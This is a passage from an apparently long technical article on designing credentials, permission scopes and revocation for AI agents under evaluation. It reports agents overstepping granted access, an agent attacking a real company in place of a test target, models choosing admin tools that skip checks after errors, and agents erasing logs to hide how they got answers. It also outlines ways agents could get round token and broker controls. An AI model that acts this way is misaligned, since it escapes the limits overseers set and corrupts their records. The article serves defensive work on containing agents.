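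*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems, and macaroons or Biscuits for looser networks of agents. An evaluation platform is centrally managed, so token exchange is probably the better default. It also leaves the issuer with a record of every token whose permissions were narrowed.

### Tokens bound to a key

`output-store` can check the `sub` field because the caller also presents a certificate, but many services don't accept such certificates. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which gives similar protection. The caller creates a key pair, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. Each request then includes a short proof that the caller has signed with the private key. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of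 the token. The service can also require the proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied.

The service checks that the proof matches the request, is recent, and uses the key tied to the token. If an agent posts such a token on a message board, an agent in another run can't use it without the key. The proof also stops a compromised `pkg-mirror` from reusing a token elsewhere, because each proof is valid for only one address. Fett and colleagues consider this more practical than the `aud` check, which many organisations have found too cumbersome. An institution with three services of its own can reasonably use both.

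The protection largely disappears if the agent can use the key. Suppose a secure component in the sandbox signs proofs on request but never releases the private key. The agent can still have the component sign a proof for another run's request, or prepare proofs with future dates and pass them on. In the standard's example, a bank employee generates proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. The service can block proofs prepared in advance by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value it supplies, but this doesn't stop an agent from getting proofs signed for another run while both runs are active.

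If the harness keeps the key and signs only the requests it sends, the agent can't produce proofs for other runs, but it can still ask the harness to make any request the token permits.

The proof also doesn't cover the request's content or the query parameters in its URL, so it remains valid if either changes after the permission check. Silverlock therefore has the harness finalize the complete request, check that exact version, and send it unchanged.

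### Credential brokers

Some services accept only a long-lived key, so an agent can't use a narrower token with them. Suppose `pkg-mirror` were a commercial product with a single API key for the whole institution. An agent that held the key could do everything the key allows. A credential broker solves this by keeping the key and making approved calls for the run.

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, describes a detailed design. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the IETF. Hartman submitted this version on 29 March 2026, and it reached its stated expiry on 30 September. It was an individual proposal and never had the standing of an IETF standard. The draft describes three ways to provide access:

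| Method | What the agent holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The broker makes the call itself | Nothing the service would accept | Every call depends on the broker |
| The broker uses the real key to get a short-lived token for the agent | A temporary token | The service must be able to issue such tokens |
| The broker gives the agent the real key and cancels it afterwards | The real key | If the cancellation fails, the key keeps working |

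Hartman recommends short-lived tokens where possible, because calls through a broker are slower and the broker has to support every service's request format. An evaluator may reasonably prefer to have the broker make the calls, since an agent can't pass on a credential it never had, and a small delay rarely affects a test. Short-lived tokens can be too broad for a task. GitHub's tokens, for example, can limit access to a repository but not to a particular version of its code. The evaluator could instead prepare a separate copy of `calendar-lib` whose history ends at `4f2a91c`.

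When the agent requests a package from the commercial mirror, the run's proxy sends the request to the broker with the run's token. The broker checks the token, confirms that it covers the package, adds the API key and calls `pkg-mirror`. It then returns the package and logs the run identity with the request. The mirror's log shows only the institution's key, so investigators would need the broker's log to tell runs apart.

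Hartman splits the broker into two components. One decides whether to approve a request but can't access any credentials. The other can access the credentials but acts only on signed approvals. The agent submits a written reason with each request. The reason goes into the log for later investigations, but the deciding component must ignore it, so the agent can't gain access by writing a persuasive one.

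#### When the broker fails

If the broker stops working, every run that depends on it loses access. Hartman's design grants nothing when the store of secrets, the audit log or either component is unavailable. This is the safe choice, but the draft warns that staff under pressure may create undocumented workarounds. In an evaluation, an outage can also distort the scores, because an agent that can't download a package may fail a task it would otherwise have solved. The harness should mark the affected runs as invalid and start new ones.

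A break-in is worse than an outage. Hartman's draft lists eleven threats and rates only one as critical, an attacker taking over the component that handles the credentials. The draft's main example is LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to its software packages and took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Splitting the broker reduces this risk but can't remove it, because one component must hold the secret in memory while using it.

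Agents under evaluation would also call the broker constantly, giving them many chances to find a flaw in it. Each broker should therefore hold as few secrets as possible. The one for `pkg-mirror` needs only the mirror's key, not the issuer's signing key.

#### When the broker obeys the wrong request

A broker, like a harness, can become a confused deputy. Its API key for `pkg-mirror` might permit uploads as well as downloads. If the broker checks only that the run is genuine, the mirror will accept an agent's upload even if the run's own token doesn't permit it. The broker must therefore compare every request with the permissions in that token. It must also take the service's address from its own settings, because if the agent could supply the address, the broker might send the institution's key to a machine the agent chose.

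Hartman suggests monitoring for requests that don't fit the agent's identity and task. This is a useful second check, but it depends on recognizing that a request is suspicious. Comparing the request with the token would block the upload even if it looked ordinary.

The broker also can't control requests that never reach it. Hartman recommends that the network block direct connections from agents to any service behind the broker, because a compromised agent won't use the broker unless it has to. A later draft by Sweeney (July 2026) also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents. It gives them delegation tokens for specific operations and resources, using existing standards instead of a new token format.

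### A package mirror shared by every run

Every run in the example may download packages from `pkg-mirror`, so that permission can't separate the runs. It can still be precise if the token names a fixed list of approved packages and versions, which would exclude later releases of `calendar-lib`. The list's name should include a digest of its contents. Otherwise, someone could edit the list during a run and change what existing tokens permit.

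Runs may be able to see each other's downloads, as they could at OpenAI. Many package mirrors fetch a missing package the first time someone requests it and keep a copy, so a run that can list the stored packages can see what other runs have requested.

An evaluator could prevent this by filling the mirror with every approved package before the runs start and then making it read-only. The mirror should also hide download counts and recent activity. A run could still try to signal by slowing the mirror for everyone, but that would carry very little information. However, somebody has to know in advance which packages the agents will need. If that isn't possible, each run can have a separate view of the mirror, where only the run that requested a new package can see it. This uses more storage and network traffic, but it lets agents choose packages the evaluator didn't foresee.

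### A subagent that needs part of the access

Suppose the agent starts subagent `sub-1` to find the fault in `calendar-lib`. The subagent needs to read the repository but not write the patch. It should get only the permissions that the agent requests for it and the run already has, and its token should expire no later than the run's. If the agent also requests `solutions/repair-042`, the subagent still gets access only to the repository, because the run itself has no access to `solutions/repair-042`.

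The issuer can produce this smaller token through token exchange, with the subagent in the `act` field. The run's proxy could also add restrictions to a macaroon. *CAPMAS* gives an example with three agents. An orchestrator limits its macaroon to one area of a database and passes it to a manager. The manager further restricts it to read-only access and passes it to the agent that queries the database.

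*AgentCap* (2026), another design for agent permissions, treats a request for more permissions than the parent has as malformed and rejects it entirely, instead of granting the permitted part. This is probably better for an evaluation, because the rejection leaves a clear sign in the log that the agent asked for too much. But it can also stop a legitimate subagent because of a small mistake in the request.

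In *AgentCap*, the delegating agent signs each new token. The service starts from the last token in the chain and works back to the original. At every step, it verifies the signature, confirms that the permissions have only narrowed, and checks that nobody has revoked the token. It repeats these checks each time instead of relying on an earlier result. The operator decides which types of agent may delegate to each other and limits the length of the chain, because an agent could otherwise make a chain very slow to check.

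Narrow tokens for subagents achieve little if the parent and subagent share a sandbox. The subagent may be able to read the parent's token from a file, or ask the parent to write the patch. Narrow tokens are more useful when the subagent has its own sandbox and the harness holds the tokens for both. If the subagent then reads a web page with malicious instructions and follows them, it can't overwrite the patch directly. It could still mislead the parent through its answer, which no token can prevent.

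Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation between agents can branch and merge. A subagent that works for two parents could therefore combine permissions that neither parent had alone. This does little harm if both parents belong to the same run, because the run's permissions still cap the total, but if they belong to different runs, it would recreate the shared access that separate credentials are meant to prevent. The issuer should therefore refuse to give a subagent permissions from more than one run.

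### A target identified only by name

In a cybersecurity task, the agent may have permission to attack a fictional company's web server. The company's name doesn't identify that machine. In the Claude Opus 4.7 case, the agent attacked a real company with almost the same name. In token exchange, a request can identify a service by its address or by a logical name. A logical name is safe only if the issuer and the requester understand it the same way and the issuer uses it for only one service.

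A more precise token wouldn't have helped in the Opus 4.7 case, because the real company's server had no connection with the evaluator's issuer and would never have checked the token. A network gateway outside the sandbox has to enforce the restriction before traffic reaches the target. The harness creates the target machine for the run, gives it an identifier, and records its address and certificate with the gateway. When the agent asks to connect, it supplies only the identifier. The gateway looks up the address, verifies the machine's certificate, and passes the traffic on. It refuses connections to anything else.

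The gateway checks a machine's certificate as well as its address because cloud providers reuse addresses. The address of a test machine that the evaluator deleted last week may now belong to a stranger. The stranger's machine would lack the private key for the recorded certificate, so the gateway would refuse the connection.

An agent may take control of a deliberately vulnerable target and copy its private key. The agent could then make another machine pass the certificate check. The evaluator should therefore keep the key on the host computer that runs the target, outside the part the agent is supposed to attack. The target also needs network limits, or the agent could use it to reach machines that the gateway would have refused.

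## Working out which permissions a task needs

The issuer's tokens can only enforce the list of permissions someone has given the issuer for a task, so a mistake in the list affects every run of that task. The list can leave out a permission the task needs (missing access) or include one it doesn't need (excess access).

Missing permissions lower scores. Suppose an agent would solve 75% of an evaluation's tasks with the right permissions, but it lacks a permission it needs for one task in five. If those tasks are otherwise typical, the score falls to 60%. The evaluator may not notice, because a task that no agent can solve looks the same as a very hard one. An agent with an impossible task may also look for access elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Excess permissions can raise scores by letting the agent solve a task in a way the evaluator did not intend.

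The task's author can list the required permissions in advance, software can work them out from the task's text, or the agent can request access as it works.

### A list written by the task's author

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agent benchmarks, advises authors to check permissions for each task instead of applying one permissive default to the whole benchmark. For `repair-042`, the author can run the reference solution, log everything it uses, and turn the log into a list of permissions.

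The log may include access that the solution used but could have done without, such as a tool for tidying the code. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find this unneeded access. The software runs an agent on a task with all the requested permissions, then again with one permission removed, starting from the same files each time. If both runs pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. The software also confirms that removing the permission had an effect, because an agent that loses permission to read a file could still read it if it had permission to read the whole folder.

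Shi and colleagues built this to catch malicious instructions hidden in the files that guide coding agents' work on a project. It flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. On average, each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22. Longer evaluation tasks would cost more.

The test has two limits when an author uses it to shorten a list. An agent's results vary, so a failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary. Two permissions may also be substitutes. If `calendar-lib` needs a time-zone package that is available from both `pkg-mirror` and a second repository, the agent can still complete the task if it loses either source, but not if it loses both. The author therefore has to test the final list as a whole.

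That example has no single shortest list, because either source is enough and neither list contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that this can happen even when the task and the method of solving it are fixed. The task's author has to choose one list and should tell the agent which source is available.

A reference solution also shows only one way to do the task. Another agent might take a different approach that uses a debugger. If the task's author considers that approach fair, permission to use the debugger belongs on the list, even though the task can be solved without it. A list of only the permissions needed to solve the task can be too short for an evaluation, because it may test whether the agent works the way the author did.

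Authors who restrict permissions in an existing benchmark should check again that its tasks can be solved. *Permission Denied* (2026) included this check when it tested coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench under three levels of restriction. The study measures how much the restrictions reduce the agents' performance, not how much security they add.

### A list computed from the task's text

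Companies can't write a list of permissions for each task in advance, because their staff give agents new tasks all day. Noyan tested whether software could predict the permissions from the wording of a request. His dataset contains 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as `database_read` or `email_send_external`. He trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, he tested Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples in its prompt, and a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

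| Method | Tasks missing at least one needed permission | Tasks given at least one excess permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |
| Word frequencies | 43% | 33% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. A setting had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. When he made RoBERTa-large grant permissions only at high confidence, its precision rose to 0.941, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The test set also has only 100 tasks, so a measured rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 30%.

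Compared with granting all 15 permissions to every task, Noyan's full system removed 84.4% of the access, weighted by risk, while limits based on departments alone removed 27.9%. This is his main result, and it sounds better than the rates above, but it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

The full system also had rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task. The rules removed nothing the model had granted. When Noyan applied them to whole departments without the model, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. Nearly all blocked tasks used only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. He concludes that such rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission, not before the task starts.

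Many of the excess grants came from permissions that were too broad. `database_read` alone accounted for a quarter of them, and it covers both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan therefore expects finer permissions to help more than a better model would. An evaluator would have the same problem with a permission to read `calendar-lib` that didn't name a version.

Making a model more cautious doesn't solve the problem of choosing permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested models on writing file permissions for 120 command-line tasks. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models both withheld access the tasks needed and granted access the tasks didn't need.

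#### PAuth

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and derive the exact calls that a task implies. In their system, PAuth, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account. PAuth handles this in four steps:

1. Citi and Chase each receive the task's text, signed by the user.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the call that the bank should expect. Chase should expect a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
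3. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it on the way to Chase.
4. Chase accepts the transfer if it matches the expected call, and otherwise asks the user.

If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but asks about a $101 payment or a payment to anyone else.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth interrupted 29 of the tasks in their original wording and none after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones, so the rate of missing access fell from 29% to zero. It stopped all 634 calls, so the measured rate of excess access was zero with both wordings. The researchers designed these calls, so they weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of 634 with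 this result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

Missing access is also less serious with PAuth than in Noyan's study, because PAuth prompts the user instead of refusing. In an evaluation, though, there may be nobody available to answer.

The rewriting is a bigger obstacle for evaluators. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to a messaging service and add her to the necessary channels, using details in an earlier message. The rewritten version gives her name, email address and the two channels. These details make the task easier to authorize, but the agent was supposed to find them, so an evaluator who rewrote a test this way would give away part of the answer. The evaluator could put the details in a separate description that the agent never sees, but that would amount to writing the list of permissions by hand.

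Surapani and colleagues also object that someone who manipulates the task's text could obtain broader permissions than the user intended. This matters less in an evaluation, where the task's author controls the text, unless the task includes outside material such as a public bug report.

### Access requested during the run

Neither a policy author nor a model can foresee every permission an agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes starting the agent with a small baseline of permissions and letting it request more. The owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope, in advance. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of access altogether, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in the same session.

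Permissions above the baseline cost the agent part of a budget for every minute it holds them. The cost per minute is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term in the brackets for each extra permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has.

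For example, suppose an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, and now wants to read a public repository's code. It has one of the three forbidden properties, so s is 1.5 and reading uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the repository would add a second property, a channel to the outside. That would raise s to 3, and reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that held both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units. In the paper's example, an agent that reads first and holds write access for only six of the 20 minutes uses 93.

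The paper also simulates an agent that follows a malicious instruction to copy its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories, but its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling blocks it from publishing anything, and the owner receives one combined request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the parameters in both examples for illustration, so there are no measured rates of missing or excess access. The limits also hold only if all the agent's access goes through the issuer, and the agents in the 2026 incidents found a lot of access that didn't.

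Per-minute charges and visible prices would cause trouble in an evaluation. A slower model would use up more of its budget than a faster one for the same work. Visible prices can also reveal which resources are sensitive, as the paper acknowledges. If `solutions/repair-042` had a high price, the agent would learn that the folder exists and is worth opening. The envelope would still be useful to evaluators without prices or a budget.

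### How agents use excess access

Excess access does more harm when agents use it, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite evidence that many do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were standard tools, and three had more privilege than the task needed, such as one that used an administrator's powers to skip the normal checks. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, while the high-privilege tools always worked.

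The researchers counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a standard tool to try. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and exceeded 30% for six of the 11 models. Failures often triggered this behaviour. GPT-5.2 did this in 53 scenarios, but the high-privilege tool was its first choice in only five of them. In one scenario, an agent had to enrol a student in a course. When the enrolment service was briefly unavailable, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that ignored the enrolment rules.

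Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce the rate, which fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Training aimed specifically at this behaviour worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels would help by running the same scenarios on eight models. A label might state that a tool had administrative privilege and a cost of nine out of ten. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, labels halved the original measure, from 38.4% to 19.1%. However, that measure doesn't count cases where the agent tried each standard tool once before using a high-privilege tool, which happened often. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. The share of scenarios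 that the model completed with standard tools alone rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, though it still used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

Every tool was permitted in these studies, so they don't test how well anyone chooses a scope, but they show that someone who leaves unneeded permissions on a list can't count on the agent to ignore them. Newer models may have the same problem. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on similar choices, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* reports that *FORTIS* found substantial overuse of privilege.

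The follow-up study also shows how temporary faults can distort a score. Without labels or special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each standard tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report the problem. The benchmark counted this cautious behaviour as a failure. If `pkg-mirror` fails briefly during a run, an agent like this may score lower than one that takes whatever access it can find.

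### Do these results carry over to evaluations?

The error rates come from short office and web tasks. Only 26 of the 100 PAuth tasks needed five or more calls, and the agents in the 544 scenarios had at most five turns. One cybersecurity run in Anthropic's incidents lasted almost 1,900 actions. Permissions are harder to predict for a task like that, and the agent has more opportunities to misuse any it doesn't need.

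Evaluators, however, can test a list of permissions before they use it. If software drafted permissions for ExploitGym's 898 tasks and left out needed access 21% of the time, about 189 drafts would be incomplete. They could find many of these by running the reference solutions with the drafted permissions, a check that an office doesn't have for a request someone has just typed.

However, evaluations run the same task repeatedly, so an evaluator who overlooks a missing permission may lose every run of that task, whereas an office worker without the permission would lose only one task.

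PAuth's exact matching is a poor fit for `repair-042`. Nobody can derive the patch's content from the task's text, because the evaluation tests whether the agent can produce it. PAuth would treat the content as unpredictable and ask for approval whenever the agent tried to save a patch. The evaluator would have to check only the location and allow any content, as the run's token already does.

| Way of choosing the scope | Likely missing access in `repair-042` | Likely excess access in `repair-042` |
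|---|---|---|
| Author's list | A package for a fair approach that the author didn't foresee | Tools that the reference solution used but didn't need |
| Computed from the text | All of `pkg-mirror`, if the text doesn't mention packages | Later versions of `calendar-lib`, if the permission doesn't name a version |
| Requested during the run | Anything the agent doesn't know it can ask for | Anything a hurried reviewer approves |

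The author's list should therefore be the default for evaluations. Software can draft it, and requests can deal with the gaps that remain.

### A package that nobody listed

Suppose the agent in run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` finds halfway through that the library's tests need a package called `tz-rules`, which is not on the approved list. The agent shouldn't decide whether it gets the package, and neither should whoever happens to be on call. The decision belongs to the task's author, who knows what the task is meant to measure. The author can make most such decisions before the run, by writing an envelope for the task. For `repair-042`, it could cover every package version released before version `4f2a91c` of the library, except `calendar-lib` itself and any package that contains a copy of it. The request would then go as follows:

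1. The agent asks for `tz-rules` by name and version, and the harness pauses the run's time limit.
2. The issuer compares the request with the envelope.
3. If the package is inside the envelope, the issuer grants this run permission to download that version, with an expiry no later than the run's.
4. If the package is outside it, the issuer refuses, and the harness tells the agent that the refusal is deliberate and not a temporary fault.
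5. The issuer logs the request for the author to review.

The explanation in step 4 matters because agents in the 544 scenarios often turned to more powerful tools after errors. An agent that gets a clear refusal can at least see that trying again won't help. The envelope also keeps the runs comparable, because every request for the package gets the same answer.

If the task author later finds that the task can't be solved without a package that isn't on the permission list, they should correct the list, mark the earlier runs as invalid, and have the harness start new ones for every agent under comparison. Adding the package only for the run in which an agent requested it would make that run's score incomparable with the others.

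Approving each request by hand would be a weak safeguard. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report that users of a coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. They recommend showing the owner facts from the issuer's records, such as the task and the permissions requested, instead of the agent's explanation. The harness can also group requests by task, so that the author reviews a request for `tz-rules` once instead of once for each of 200 runs.

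A language model could handle some requests that a fixed rule can't. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 1,215 access requests, wrongly approving one and wrongly refusing ten. At the same rates, 30,000 requests would lead to about 25 wrong approvals and 247 wrong refusals. Those error rates may be acceptable for packages, where the envelope already excludes the worst cases. A request for `solutions/repair-042` should never go to a model, because the issuer can refuse it by rule every time.

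## Ending access when the task ends

A run's permissions, including any the issuer adds during the run, should stop working when the run ends. Someone has to decide when that is, and the obvious signs can be unreliable. An agent may submit its patch while a program it started keeps running, or its container may crash and the attempt continue in a replacement.

For the purposes of access, a task ends when the harness stops accepting the agent's actions for that run and will not resume the attempt. Applied to run `repair-042-7c1e90ab`, this definition gives the following answers:

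| Event | Has the run ended? |
|---|---|
| The agent submits its patch | Yes, once the harness accepts the patch as final |
| The run reaches its time limit | Yes |
| A single command times out | No, because the agent can try another |
| The container crashes and the harness resumes the attempt | No |
| The container crashes and the harness gives up or starts over | Yes |
| An operator cancels the run | Yes |
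| The harness resets the container | Only if the agent has to start over |
| The agent stops, but a program it started keeps running | Yes, and the program should lose its access too |

A command that times out may still be running. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who write sandbox software for Inspect, distinguishes between a command that reached its deadline and a sandbox that didn't respond. If the sandbox didn't respond, the harness can't determine whether the command has stopped.

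Time limits for whole runs can also be misleading. Inspect's working limit excludes time spent waiting, for example for a busy model. UK AISI warns in *Setting Limits* that working time can also miss programs running in the background, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. It advises evaluators always to set a clock limit as well. In one of its examples, the working limit is 10 minutes and the clock limit is 30, so a credential for that run might have to last 30 minutes.

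After a crash, the harness may need time to determine whether the run is over. Inspect can save checkpoints and continue a failed attempt from the last one, although UK AISI notes that a checkpoint doesn't save running tools or effects outside the sandbox. The issuer shouldn't grant the run anything until the harness has determined whether it is over, and a resumed run should get new tokens.

The sandbox often has to stay up after the agent's run ends, because Inspect lets a grader run commands inside it. The harness should therefore end the agent's access and stop its programs before grading starts. Otherwise, a program the agent left running could change the patch while the grader is testing it.

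### Why the harness should declare the end

The harness already decides whether to accept a submission, enforce a limit or resume after a crash, so it is the natural component to mark the run as finished. It should record the end time and notify the issuer, which then cancels the run's credentials.

The agent's submission can prompt the decision to end access but should not determine it. An agent that wanted more time could avoid reporting that it had finished. An honest agent may have forgotten a program it started an hour earlier, and a crashed agent can't report anything. OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide from the evaluator how they had obtained an answer. A record of the run's end should therefore not depend on anything the agent can edit.

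The harness can fail too. NVIDIA's evaluation software has emergency clean-up code that stops leftover containers when the program exits or receives a signal to stop, but this code can't run if the machine loses power. The harness therefore needs to send the issuer regular confirmation that a run is still active, and the issuer should treat the run as ended if it receives no confirmation for a long time.

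### Residual access time

Residual access time measures how long a credential outlasts its run. If V is the moment the credential stops being valid and E is the end of the run, then

residual access time = V − E, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose an evaluator allows up to 34 hours for a long cybersecurity task and issues a token that lasts that long. If the agent finishes after 10 hours, the token stays valid for another 24. A six-hour token would leave no residual access time, but it would expire four hours before the agent finished. With a fixed expiry, the evaluator has to plan for the slowest run, so the token stays valid after any faster run ends. Even the slowest run may last longer than planned, for example if the harness pauses its time limit while the issuer considers a request for a package.

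Many short tasks can leave a lot of access behind. Artis (2026), in *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, gives the example of a 15-minute credential that stays valid for 13 minutes after a two-minute task ends. In the article on agent identity, Artis multiplies those 13 minutes by 100 parallel agents, each running 1,000 tasks a day, to get 21,666 hours a day. That total is too high because each agent can fit only 720 two-minute tasks into a day. The corrected total is 15,600 hours a day, or an average of 650 credentials outliving their tasks at any given moment.

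### Revocation and its delays

The harness can shorten the residual time by having the issuer revoke the token when the run ends. The residual time then lasts until every service has received the revocation or the token expires, whichever comes first. If the issuer revokes the 34-hour token after 10 hours and the last service receives the revocation 30 seconds later, the residual time is 30 seconds instead of 24 hours.

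Artis is designed to spread a revocation in under 30 seconds, but the article doesn't report a measurement. It also tolerates clock differences of up to 30 seconds, so a service might accept a token up to 30 seconds after it expires. An evaluator should measure both delays on its own services and add any time the harness takes to detect that the run has ended.

Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets and issuing credentials, manages credentials through leases, which record how long a credential lasts and whether its holder can renew it. Vault revokes the credential when its lease expires or when an operator ends the lease early. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* gives the example of access keys for Amazon's cloud, which Vault deletes from Amazon's systems as soon as it revokes the lease.

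Revocation can be delayed or fail. According to HashiCorp's *lease revoke*, Vault's revoke command queues the request unless the operator asks it to wait for completion. A harness should ask it to wait, so that the harness doesn't record access as closed while the request is still queued. If the outside system can't revoke the credential, an operator can force Vault to delete its own record anyway. HashiCorp intends this for credentials that somebody has already removed by hand. Otherwise, it could leave a working credential that Vault no longer tracks.

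Vault can also store fixed passwords. These don't have leases, even though Vault sometimes returns a lease duration with them. If a harness reads such a password from Vault and gives it to a run, revoking the run's Vault token won't change the password. The harness has to replace the password in the system that accepts it.

### Why a revoked token may still work

Services can check signed tokens without contacting the issuer, but revoking a token doesn't change its signature or expiry. A service that checks nothing else will accept a revoked token until it expires, so the 34-hour token would again leave 24 hours of access.

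The service can check every token with the issuer, so that tokens stop working when their run ends, but then every request depends on the issuer. Alternatively, the issuer can send each service a list of runs that have ended, and the service can refuse any token whose `sub` field identifies a run on the list. An entry needs to stay on the list only until the run's last token would have expired.

Short-lived tokens keep this list short. If 30,000 runs end evenly over 10 hours, 50 end each minute. With five-minute tokens, the list holds about 250 entries at a time. With 34-hour tokens issued shortly before the runs end, it would grow to 30,000 entries.

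### Short credentials with renewal

The issuer can supply a series of short-lived tokens while the run is active instead of one long-lived token. If each token lasts five minutes, access ends within five minutes of the run's end, even if every revocation message is lost. A 10-hour run needs about 120 of these tokens, or 150 if the run's proxy fetches each replacement a minute early to avoid gaps. At 120 tokens each, 30,000 simultaneous 10-hour runs need 3.6 million tokens, an average of 100 per second.

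Short-lived tokens make an issuer failure more disruptive. If the issuer is down for six minutes, every run with five-minute tokens loses access for at least part of that time, while runs with longer-lived tokens may be unaffected. The harness should treat the runs that lost access as invalid, as it does after a broker outage.

Which program renews a credential also matters. Vault's periodic tokens stay valid indefinitely as long as something renews them within a set period. HashiCorp presents renewal as a sign that the system using the token is still running. In an evaluation, though, a program that the agent left running could renew the token after the agent had stopped. Artis's design also lets the agent request renewals, but it limits their number and doesn't let them add permissions.

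For an evaluation, it is safer if only the run's proxy can request a replacement credential and the issuer first checks with the harness that the run is still active. Each run should also have a final deadline that no renewal can extend. Vault supports this with an explicit maximum time to live, which applies even to periodic tokens. Without one, Vault's default limit of 32 days applies to ordinary tokens.

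### Credentials tied to a container or job

Some systems invalidate a credential when the computing object it belongs to is deleted. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, can tie a token to a pod, a group of containers it manages together. The token contains the pod's name and unique identifier. If the harness deletes the pod and creates another with the same name, the new pod has a different identifier and the old token stops working, so a retry can't use the first attempt's token.

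According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, a pod's token lasts one hour by default, and Kubernetes refreshes it while the pod exists. The central server, which handles requests to the cluster, rejects the token once the pod is gone. If the deletion gets stuck, the server starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the deletion time in the pod's record. A service that checks the token offline can't tell whether the pod still exists, so it accepts the token until it expires. The document advises services that need certainty to submit the token to the central server for review.

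If the harness keeps a pod after the run ends, for grading or to investigate a failure, the pod's token stays valid and Kubernetes keeps refreshing it. The harness can avoid this by turning off the pod's automatic token and requesting one tied to a separate Kubernetes object called a Secret. It can then delete the Secret at the end of the run to invalidate the token, and keep the pod.

Kubernetes keeps no central list of the short-lived tokens it has issued and can't directly revoke an individual token. An administrator can delete and recreate the service account, but this cancels every token issued for that account, including those of any other runs. According to *Kubernetes service account tokens*, tokens must also last at least 10 minutes.

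GitHub Actions gives each job its own token, which GitHub says expires when the job finishes or when the token reaches its maximum lifetime. On GitHub's own machines, a job and its token can last up to six hours. On a customer's machine, a job can run for up to five days, but GitHub can refresh the token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub suggests a personal access token or another method. An evaluator who used a personal access token for a two-day run would give the agent a credential that belongs to a person and doesn't automatically expire when the job ends.

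The table compares the methods for a run that lasts 10 hours.

| Credential | What happens when the run ends | Residual access time |
|---|---|---|
| 34-hour token | Nothing | 24 hours |
| 34-hour token with revocation | The services learn of it within 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| 34-hour token with revocation, checked offline | Nothing that the service can detect | 24 hours |
| Five-minute tokens | The issuer stops renewing them | Up to 5 minutes |
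| Kubernetes pod token, checked by the central server | The harness deletes the pod | Usually seconds, if the harness deletes the pod at once |
| Kubernetes pod token, checked offline | Nothing that the service can detect | Up to 1 hour |

GitHub's job token is not included because a 10-hour run would exceed the six-hour limit on GitHub's machines. For most evaluations, the best choice is probably short-lived tokens that are renewed during the run and revoked when it ends. Revocation ends most access within seconds, and the short expiry limits the damage if a revocation message doesn't arrive.

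### What a run can leave behind

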